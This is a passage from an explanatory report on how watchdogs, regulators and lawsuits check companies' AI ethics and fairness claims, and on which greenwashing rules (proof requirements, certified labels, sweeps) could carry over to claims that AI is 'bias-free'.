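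Part of the fall comes from the researchers adding new questions and companies, such as xAI. But some developers also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, which was still among the top three, had disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but no longer did so.

The index has some influence on companies. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked developers to submit their own reports, and on average each company released new information on nearly 17 of the 100 questions. Much of that year's improvement came from these reports. In 2025 several important companies, including Anthropic, sent no report, so the researchers searched for the information themselves. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank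 but have little reason to seek a high one.

Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort companies put into answering its questions. It also doesn't measure conduct, so a developer could get full marks for reporting its bias tests even if the tests showed its model was badly biased.

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social and environmental performance, looks for more basic information from a larger group. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* gives these figures for 200 technology companies:

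| What the company published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Principles for ethical AI | 77 |
| Principles that include respect for human rights | 41 |
| An explanation of how it governs AI internally | 24 |
| Proof of a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of its AI | 0 |

Nine companies published AI principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 in 2024, which the alliance considers a setback. A principles page is weak evidence of good conduct, so it is more useful to know that at least 53 companies have published principles without explaining who in the company applies them.

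The World Benchmarking Alliance also works with investors who manage more than $11 trillion and have questioned companies about their AI governance, according to its *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026). Investors can ask for documents that a company would not show a campaign group. But the alliance says some companies with no published AI principles have persistently failed to respond even to these investors.

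### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team discussed the rest.

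The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Apple signed about ten months after the other late joiners, so it had less time to publish anything.

A "no" means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Eleven companies scored zero on this, but some may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

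A "yes" score can also be too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that make no audio or image models got all four points for watermarking such content, which is 13% of the total and equal to Apple's entire score.

The study shows how scoring can miss a fairness promise. In one commitment, the companies promised to prioritise research on AI's risks to society, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination". Wang, Huang and colleagues scored this commitment with four questions, about trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children. They took the questions from one sentence of the commitment, which names those four subjects but not bias. Other questions cover testing and reporting on risks to society in general,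 but none of the 30 is specifically about whether a company had worked to reduce bias.

The researchers blame the vague commitments for many of their disagreements. They also point out that the White House created no way to monitor whether companies kept their word. As a result, the first comprehensive assessment came out two years after the first companies signed.

### Trackers of missed and changed promises

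Small groups can work faster by following one promise or one web page. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that by 10 February 2025 they would adopt policies for evaluating risk, with "red lines" for their most advanced models. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) published a tracker of what the companies had done and found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. The test is strict, since a company could fail by leaving one element out of an otherwise serious policy.

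A tracker can also compare old and new versions of a document. The Midas Project did this and noticed that Google had removed words such as "equity" from its responsible AI page. The comparison requires no access to the company, and the company can't easily dispute the result. It is harder to show that a company has broken a promise that is still on its website. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, Nolan reported, the company answered that the group had misread OpenAI's framework.

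Projects that monitor AI companies often depend on very few people. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, ran AI Lab Watch, which rated companies' safety practices, and AI Safety Claims, which examined their arguments that their models were safe. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated both in September 2025. The institute still uses an extended version of AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, and takes its indicators for safety frameworks from another group, SaferAI. Sharing work saves effort, but ratings that appear independent may then have the same errors or omissions.

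### Complaints about HireVue and Aon

Some groups take their findings to a regulator. In November 2019 the privacy group EPIC complained to the FTC about HireVue, whose video-interview software at the time scored candidates partly on their facial expressions. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, these made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score.

HireVue advertised its tools as a way to eliminate bias in hiring. EPIC doubted this, but it based its deception charge on HireVue's statement that it did not use facial recognition, which was easier to disprove. EPIC also argued that it was unfair to judge people with secret algorithms they could not challenge, citing international AI principles that the United States had endorsed, including one on fairness. The FTC may consider established public policy when it decides whether a practice is unfair, so EPIC was trying to give voluntary principles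 some legal force.

In January 2021 HireVue announced that it would stop analysing faces, saying the technology "wasn't worth the concern", according to EPIC (2021). It continued to analyse candidates' speech and behaviour. The complaint probably contributed to the decision, although HireVue was facing wider public criticism. Because HireVue acted voluntarily, the case set no rule for other vendors.

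The ACLU challenged fairness claims more directly in May 2024, when it complained to the FTC about Aon, a consulting company that sells tests for screening job applicants. Aon says it conducts more than 30 million assessments a year. ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) quotes Aon's marketing, which described the tests as "bias-free" and as having "no adverse impact". One page said they were "scientifically proven not to have bias for or against any groups of applicants". Aon also told applicants that there was "no possibility of bias".

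The ACLU objected to three products:

- **ADEPT-15**, a personality test, asks about traits that closely match the criteria for diagnosing autism and some mental health conditions. One statement that applicants had to rate was about having difficulty telling how people feel from their faces.
- **vidAssess-AI** uses AI to assess video interviews for the same personality traits, so the ACLU said it had the same problem and added new risks.
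- **gridChallenge** tests thinking skills through games. Aon's own research found that Asian, black, Hispanic and multiracial people scored lower on average than white people, with the largest gap for black people.

An average gap in scores does not prove adverse impact, because selection rates also depend on where an employer sets the pass mark. But a company that advertises "no adverse impact" needs evidence for that claim at the pass marks its customers use. Aon told Legal Dive that its tests followed industry best practice and official guidelines, and that employers used them alongside other checks.

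Law360 reported that the FTC and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) were both investigating Aon. The ACLU had filed a discrimination charge with the EEOC on behalf of an autistic, biracial applicant. Neither agency has publicly announced a result. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth, reports that in September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close all investigations of disparate-impact charges by the end of that month. That may have ended at least part of the case against Aon.

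The FTC gave up disparate-impact claims in August 2026, which undermines the ACLU's argument that selling the tests was unfair. The ACLU's deception argument should still hold because, under the approach the FTC took to IntelliVision, Aon needed evidence for the words "bias-free" before publishing them, regardless of the agency's current view of disparate impact.

The ACLU also preserved evidence. Its *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024) summarises how the tests worked, using information that had previously been public. A watchdog that doesn't keep copies may find that a company has removed the documents it needs.

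### The November 2026 lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies that develop AI. They asked a court in San Francisco to freeze development of the most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). When the blog reported the suit the next day, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response.

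The groups are relying on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice is unlawful, a plaintiff normally has to show that it breaks another law. The groups identify five practices, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. Letting AI systems improve themselves is a common research goal, and persuading a judge that it is illegal may be the hardest part of the case.

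Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups rely mainly on what the companies themselves have said about the risks. They cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. The groups write that "Defendants are not wrong" about these risks.

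The suit is more about conduct than false promises. The groups argue that the companies' warnings were true and that the companies should have acted on them, whereas the plaintiff in a typical ethics-washing case argues that a company's reassurances were false. If the groups win, other companies may say less in public about the dangers of their products, a version of greenhushing. Companies that sell shares would still have to tell investors about serious risks.

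The groups must first show that they have standing, the right to bring the case. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, a rule that would now stop Marc Kasky from suing Nike. A nonprofit that has bought nothing from an AI company can still qualify. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet the requirement if it spent staff time and other resources responding to a threat to its mission, not counting resources spent preparing the lawsuit. The groups would therefore need to show, for example, that they diverted staff from other work to deal with harm from the companies' models.

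California's attorney general does not have to meet this test. His suit against OpenAI, filed four days later, is also closer to an ethics-washing case, because he alleges the company misled the public about its safeguards.

### Software that flags suspicious claims

Most watchdogs can't read everything that thousands of companies publish. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) describes a system the two built to look for exaggerated claims about AI. They trained and tested it on material from 4,892 companies listed in mainland China, covering 2019 to mid-2025.

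The system extracts specific claims from a company's reports, such as having developed its own AI model. It finds related images and video from the company's presentations and assesses whether they support or contradict each claim. It then checks the claims against evidence that is harder to fake, including patents, job advertisements, research spending and purchases of computing equipment. Wen and Guo say this helps catch companies that use careful wording in official filings but make bolder claims in promotional videos.

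The system achieved an F1 score of 0.882 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of real cases it finds with the share of its accusations that are correct. If the two shares were equal, about 12 of every 100 accusations would be false. The proportion of false accusations would probably be higher if exaggeration were rarer among the companies being checked than in the test data. In a trial with 14 regulatory analysts, the system's reports cut the time they needed for each case by 43% and raised the rate at which they found real cases by 28%. Using the system to assist analysts is sensible because a person examines the evidence before anyone accuses the company.

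The accuracy figures may also be too high. To find likely cases for the test data, Wen and Guo looked for companies that talked about AI unusually often but invested unusually little in it. The finished system also uses investment data, so it may have partly learned to repeat this rule. Human experts reviewed about 8,000 of the 88,412 examples. The labels did, however, match most of the violations that China's securities regulator had confirmed.

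The system detects AI washing, not ethics-washing. Software could easily find every vendor that calls its product "bias-free", but checking those claims would require other evidence. Patents and job advertisements may show whether a company really develops AI, but they reveal little about whether its hiring tool treats women fairly.

### Why fairness claims get less attention

None of the four scorecards would reliably detect a false fairness claim:

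| Scorecard | How it covers fairness |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Includes a benchmark that measures fairness along with other qualities |
| Transparency Index | Scores what developers disclose, not how fair their models are |
| World Benchmarking Alliance | Counts published principles and human rights assessments |
| White House study | Has no specific question about reducing bias |

One reason is that watchdogs have focused on the largest AI developers. The AI Safety Index, the Transparency Index and the White House study do not cover HireVue, Aon, Workday or IntelliVision, although companies like these sell the products most likely to be marketed as unbiased. Another reason is that a general-purpose model has no single error rate for a scorecard to report.

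Another reason is that outsiders often can't get the data they need. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify most of what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also can't always tell a company with poor safety practices from one that has good practices but publishes little about them. An environmental group can compare a green fund's name with its list of investments, but someone checking a hiring tool needs the applicants' results, their race and sex, and some measure of who was qualified. Most outsiders who have tested fairness claims had an unusual source of data, such as the court records that ProPublica used to study COMPAS.

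Chen and colleagues argue that people working inside the companies are best placed to detect harm early and most need legal protection. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it would not help an engineer who knew that a "bias-free" hiring tool had failed its bias tests.

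## Which greenwashing rules would work for AI fairness claims?

The greenwashing rules that would transfer best require a company to hold evidence for a claim and explain what it measured. Regulators can already apply them to many AI vendors. Rules on vague words and uncertified seals would help too, but the EU's versions protect only consumers, and vendors sell much of the AI they call unbiased to employers and other businesses. A single official test of fairness for all AI would not work.

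### What others have proposed

Dhanorkar, who studies corporate sustainability, concludes from greenwashing that AI needs common standards, disclosure of material effects, independent verification and serious penalties. Companies, researchers and public bodies had published 84 sets of AI ethics principles by 2019 and more than 200 by 2023, so a company can pick whichever suits it. Environmental reporting had a similar problem until groups such as the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board set measures for each industry, which let investors compare companies.

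Dhanorkar's evidence on penalties is less helpful. He cites Volkswagen's emissions scandal, which cost it more than $30 billion, and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which exposed BP to billions in costs. But both companies paid mainly for pollution, not advertising, so these cases are better evidence for punishing harmful conduct than for punishing false claims.

Seele and Schultz used regulators' and campaigners' lists of greenwashing tactics to classify machinewashing. It can mislead through words, images, omissions, symbolic actions or lobbying. Advertising law can deal with the first three, but it rarely covers a powerless ethics board or a lobbying campaign. Seele and Schultz proposed a research programme, not a set of rules, and they noted some obstacles to applying greenwashing rules to AI. AI's harms are less visible than an oil spill, few outsiders can see how a system works, and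 an update can change a product after someone has checked it.

### The techniques compared

| Technique | Would it work for fairness claims? | What would have to change | Who could use it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on vague claims | Partly, by requiring an explanation beside words such as "bias-free" | The EU's automatic ban covers only environmental claims | The FTC, through guidance; EU authorities, case by case |
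| Proof before the claim | Yes | Little in the US; a clearer duty on companies in the EU | The FTC, US states and EU authorities |
| Certified labels only | Yes, for seals aimed at consumers | Cover seals aimed at businesses too | EU authorities, if the seal counts as "social" |
| Required method | Only for one use of AI at a time | Someone has to choose the measures for each use | Legislatures; the FTC could recommend measures |
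| Regulators' fines | Yes | The FTC needs wider power to fine first offences | US states, Britain's CMA and EU authorities |
| Lawsuits by groups | Yes, where groups may sue | US groups usually need a loss of their own | Consumer associations in Germany and some other countries |
| Sweeps | Yes for finding claims, less so for testing them | Officials must ask for the test results | The FTC, the CMA and EU authorities |

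According to JD Supra, the FTC's Green Guides presume that vague, general environmental claims are misleading. The agency could publish similar guides on fairness without a new law, advising vendors to define "unbiased" wherever they use it. The EU would have to amend its greenwashing directive. The directive's introduction says that excellent environmental performance alone cannot justify calling a product "responsible", because the word also covers social characteristics. But this does not ban "responsible AI", which most people probably wouldn't take as an environmental claim.

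The EU's ban on advertising a legal requirement as a special feature extends beyond environmental claims. The AI Act will require developers of credit-scoring systems to check their data for bias. Once that rule applies, a lending app that advertises such a check as something unusual might break the ban.

**Proof.** The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), a non-binding guide to the directive, says in its answer on social characteristics that companies should be able to produce evidence for their factual claims. In Germany, however, a person who challenges a social claim must first show that it is wrong, according to PwC Deutschland's *Werbung mit Green Claims und Social Claims in Deutschland 2026* (2026). EU law lets courts demand evidence from the company where that seems appropriate, but a watchdog can't count on it. The burden of proof matters more for fairness than for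 most claims because the vendor usually has the only test data.

**Fines.** To seek penalties for a first offence, the FTC could try the approach it used against Walmart and Kohl's and send AI vendors its earlier rulings on unsupported product claims. A vendor would probably reply that those rulings didn't explain how to test for bias. The FTC couldn't rely on the IntelliVision order instead, because the law doesn't let it base these penalties on consent orders.

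In Germany, consumer associations, competition associations and rival companies do most of the enforcing, according to the law firm Heuking's guide *The Use of So-Called Sustainability Labels Under the EmpCo Directive* (2026). They usually begin with a costly cease-and-desist letter and go to court if the company refuses to settle.

An official who sweeps the market for vendors claiming to be "bias-free" can find them all in an afternoon, but won't learn whether the claims are true. In 1971 the FTC began ordering whole industries, including carmakers, to submit the evidence behind their advertising, and published their responses. It still has the power to demand such reports. A sweep of hiring software that required the same evidence would at least show which vendors had done any testing.

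### Is carbon easier to measure than fairness?

Unlike carbon emissions, fairness has no common unit. A company can convert its greenhouse gases into tonnes of carbon dioxide, add them up and compare the total with last year's, but it can't add a gap in false-positive rates to a gap in selection rates. One of the dataset builders whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed counted more than two dozen definitions of fairness in the research literature. Another said that race works differently in a South Asian country than in America, so even the choice of which groups to compare depends on the place.

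But the carbon unit also depends on a choice of time period. A tonne of methane counts as about 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide if you measure its warming effect over 100 years, and more than 80 over 20 years. Official reporting generally uses 100 years. People also dispute whether a company should count the emissions of its suppliers and customers, which are often the largest part of the total, and whether paying for tree planting cancels out any emissions.

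Regulators responded partly by making companies explain their claims. Under the Commission's guidance, a company may advertise a product's "reduced CO2 impact" if it gives the details clearly on the same package or page and the reduction comes from real improvements in production. Legislators banned offset-based claims about products outright, but the Commission says authorities must still judge offset claims about a whole company case by case.

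Both approaches could work for fairness. A vendor could state which measure it used, and legislators could rule out the weakest definitions. The closest equivalent to an offset claim is calling a system "unbiased" because it does not take race as an input. A law could ban that claim without deciding which of the stronger definitions is right.

Even with disclosure, a hiring tool can become fairer by one measure and less fair by another when the groups' base rates differ, whereas a company that burns less fuel improves on almost every carbon measure at once. Any required method of measuring fairness therefore has to suit the use. A regulator could require companies to report both kinds of error rate for each group for face recognition, and both selection rates and error rates for hiring, even where these conflict. This would follow the industry-by-industry approach that Dhanorkar describes.

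### Inspection, updates, buyers and politics

The other differences between green claims and fairness claims are real but easy to exaggerate. Outsiders need records to detect bias in a model, just as they need them to work out a shirt's carbon footprint. A clothing company can collect fuel bills and suppliers' invoices, but the maker of a hiring tool depends on its customers for data on applicants. Consumer products are easier to check, because a watchdog can buy a chatbot or a door lock and test it.

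Unlike a shirt, an AI product may change after its maker tests it. A fairness claim should therefore name the version tested, and the vendor should withdraw the claim when it replaces that version. The directive may help, because it bans companies from hiding it from consumers when an update will make a digital product work worse. The European Parliament and the Council had in mind cases such as an update that slows down a smartphone. A consumer group could argue that the ban also covers an update that makes a face-recognition lock reject more women, though nobody seems to have tested this argument.

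In applying greenwashing rules to AI fairness claims, whom the advertising addresses matters more than whether the people harmed bought the product. Most people harmed by a factory's pollution haven't bought its products, just as people harmed by a biased hiring tool have seldom bought it. Green claims often target shoppers, so the EU put its new rules in consumer law, which excludes sales between businesses unless a country chooses to extend it. A separate EU directive bans misleading advertising to businesses, but it has no list of automatically banned claims. American law reaches further, and the FTC could act against IntelliVision even though the company sold to manufacturers and installers.

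Climate is also a political subject. According to Dhanorkar, by 2023 legislators in several US states had introduced more than 150 bills to discourage companies from adopting environmental, social and governance standards. Large financial companies such as BlackRock and JP Morgan later retreated from climate commitments.

A fairness rule that names one official measure would be just as exposed to a change of government. The FTC has already called the four-fifths rule suspect. A rule that makes vendors state their own measure and prove they meet it may last longer, since commissioners of both parties voted for the IntelliVision order.

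### Does a "fair AI" seal count as a sustainability label?

A "fair AI" seal on a consumer app probably counts as a sustainability label in the EU if it indicates that the app treats different groups equally. The directive lists equal treatment as an example of a social characteristic, and its introduction says the term has a broad meaning that includes a product's social "impact and performance".

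A reasonable argument against this reading is that most of the directive's examples concern how companies treat workers and others in the supply chain, not how a product affects its users. The Commission's guide answers 21 questions, none of them about AI. The closest is about vegan labels, which may count as sustainability labels depending on the context and on what an average consumer would understand.

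By that test, a seal that mentions discrimination probably counts, while one that promises only accuracy or security probably doesn't. "Ethical AI" is harder to classify, but the directive also lists ethical commitments, such as animal welfare, so a cautious company would assume the rule applies. The rule is new, and the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say, has not ruled on the question.

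If the seal counts, a company can't award it to itself. The Commission says a company may own the scheme and display the label, but a separate legal entity must check compliance. Heuking adds that anyone must be able to read the scheme's terms without registering. A seal created by a government outside the EU isn't exempt as a public label, so it also needs a certification scheme.

This rule would be unusually easy for a watchdog to use. To challenge a company's own "fair AI" seal, the watchdog would only have to show that no independent scheme backs it, and would not need to measure bias or choose a definition of fairness.

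Some labels are already close to meeting the conditions. The Digital Trust Label's *Digital Trust Criteria Catalogue* (2024) sets published criteria for third-party audits of digital services, including AI, in four areas, including "fair user interaction". Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020), a German foundation, proposed an AI ethics label that would rate systems on justice, transparency, privacy, accountability, reliability and environmental sustainability. The label would almost certainly fall under the rule, because it covers environmental as well as social characteristics. Both could learn from Fairtrade, which has run an ethical label for more than 35 years and says the label complies with the new law.

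Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, found that when the stakes were high, labels had a stronger effect on people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it. The labels could ease worries about data protection, but worries about how well the system performed were harder to address.

At least in Germany, the label rule doesn't cover seals meant only for businesses. Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2025), a report by the German parliament's legal affairs committee, says this holds even if consumers happen to see the seals. A vendor could therefore show employers a home-made "bias-free" badge without breaking the rule, though the badge might still be misleading advertising. If an employer copied the badge onto its careers page, the rule probably still wouldn't apply, because job applicants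 aren't buying anything.

The German committee also wants to exempt ordinary trade marks and the results of independent consumer tests. If a respected testing organisation rated chatbots for fairness, a developer could then quote its rating in advertisements. Heuking warns that the position on test seals is still uncertain and that the Commission rejects a blanket exemption for trade marks. The Rainforest Alliance, which has its own certification scheme, asks in *Bitte um Klarstellung zur Auslegung von „Nachhaltigkeitssiegeln“ in BT-Drs. 21/3327* for confirmation that none of these exemptions is absolute.

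A watchdog that runs a comparison service may also have disclosure duties. Under the directive, a trader that compares products' social characteristics for consumers must disclose its method, the products and suppliers it compared, and how it keeps the information up to date. A non-profit that publishes free ratings may not count as a trader, but it would be wise to disclose the same things.

The label rule may remove many seals. Schöllmann's *Green Claims under the new UWG* reports that German legislators expect only about 20% of companies to meet the criteria for displaying one. The rule may start slowly in other countries. Jones Day's *EU Commission Pushes for Transposition of the EmpCo Directive on Environmental Claims* reports that the Commission began proceedings against 20 member states that missed the March 2026 deadline for putting the directive into national law. Until a country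 does so, consumers and watchdogs generally can't enforce the new rules against companies there.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose a company sells a front-door lock that recognises its owner's face and advertises it as "ethical AI that treats every face fairly". It could replace that with a claim like this:

> In March 2026 an independent laboratory tested version 3.1 of this lock, at its factory settings, on 2,000 women and 2,000 men. The lock failed to recognise 2.0% of the women and 1.5% of the men when they tried to open their own lock. It mistook one person for another in fewer than 1 in 10,000 comparisons for each sex. The test did not compare skin tones. The full report is on our website.

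This wording would probably satisfy both the FTC and a European consumer authority if the figures are accurate and the company had the report before it published the claim. It no longer includes "fairly" or "every face". "Every face" implied that the company had tested the lock on people of different skin tones. The company has to do that test or admit that it hasn't.

The new text is long for an advertisement. The Commission advises companies generally not to make a green claim if they have no room to explain it, and the same advice would suit fairness claims.

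A watchdog could check the claim in five steps:

1. It saves a dated copy of the advertisement and the packaging, in case the company changes them.
2. It reads the laboratory's report and confirms the version, the settings and the number of people. It also asks who chose and paid the laboratory.
3. It repeats the arithmetic. The gap between women and men is 0.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 either way. The real gap could be as large as 1.3 points, so the company can't add that the lock works equally well for both.
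4. It buys several locks, checks which version they run and tests them on new people. Suppose the locks fail to recognise 28 of 400 women and 8 of 400 men. The gap is then 5 points, give or take about 3, which is well outside what the company's own test allows.
5. It asks the company for an explanation. If it gets no good answer, it sends the evidence to a consumer authority or, in a country such as Germany, to an association that can sue.

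The fourth step is expensive, and a test of this size can't reliably detect a gap of one or two points. The watchdog's volunteers may also differ from the laboratory's or have used the lock in worse light. But the company's claim is precise enough for the two sides to argue about evidence without first having to argue about meaning, as they would with "treats every face fairly".

If the locks sold in shops run version 3.2, the watchdog can stop at the start of the fourth step, because the company is advertising a result for a product it no longer sells.

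### Objections

Strict rules could lead vendors to say nothing about fairness, as some companies keep quiet about their environmental efforts ("greenhushing"). This is more likely with consumer products than with hiring tools. An employer that could face a discrimination suit has reason to ask about bias, so a vendor that refuses to answer may lose the sale. But the vendor might answer only in private, which would leave applicants and watchdogs knowing less than before.

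Testing would be a heavier financial burden for small companies. If a good test costs €40,000, that is 0.004% of annual revenue for a company that takes in €1 billion and 8% for one that takes in €500,000. In 2024 the Council of the European Union wanted to exempt some green claims from prior verification, to limit the burden on companies. A similar compromise for fairness claims would let a small vendor keep its evidence on file and pay for an outside check only if someone challenged the claim. The vendor should still need evidence, because an unfounded "bias-free" claim can mislead a buyer whatever the vendor's size. It also couldn't rely only on tests by the larger developer whose model it uses, since its own instructions and settings may change the results.

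In the United States, a complete ban on the phrase "ethical AI" would be vulnerable under the First Amendment, because the phrase often expresses only an opinion. A duty to explain a factual claim is easier to defend. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require factual and uncontroversial information in advertising to prevent deception. A vendor required to state which test it used would find it hard to argue that this information is controversial. It would have a better argument against a law requiring it to report its results using the government's preferred measure of fairness.
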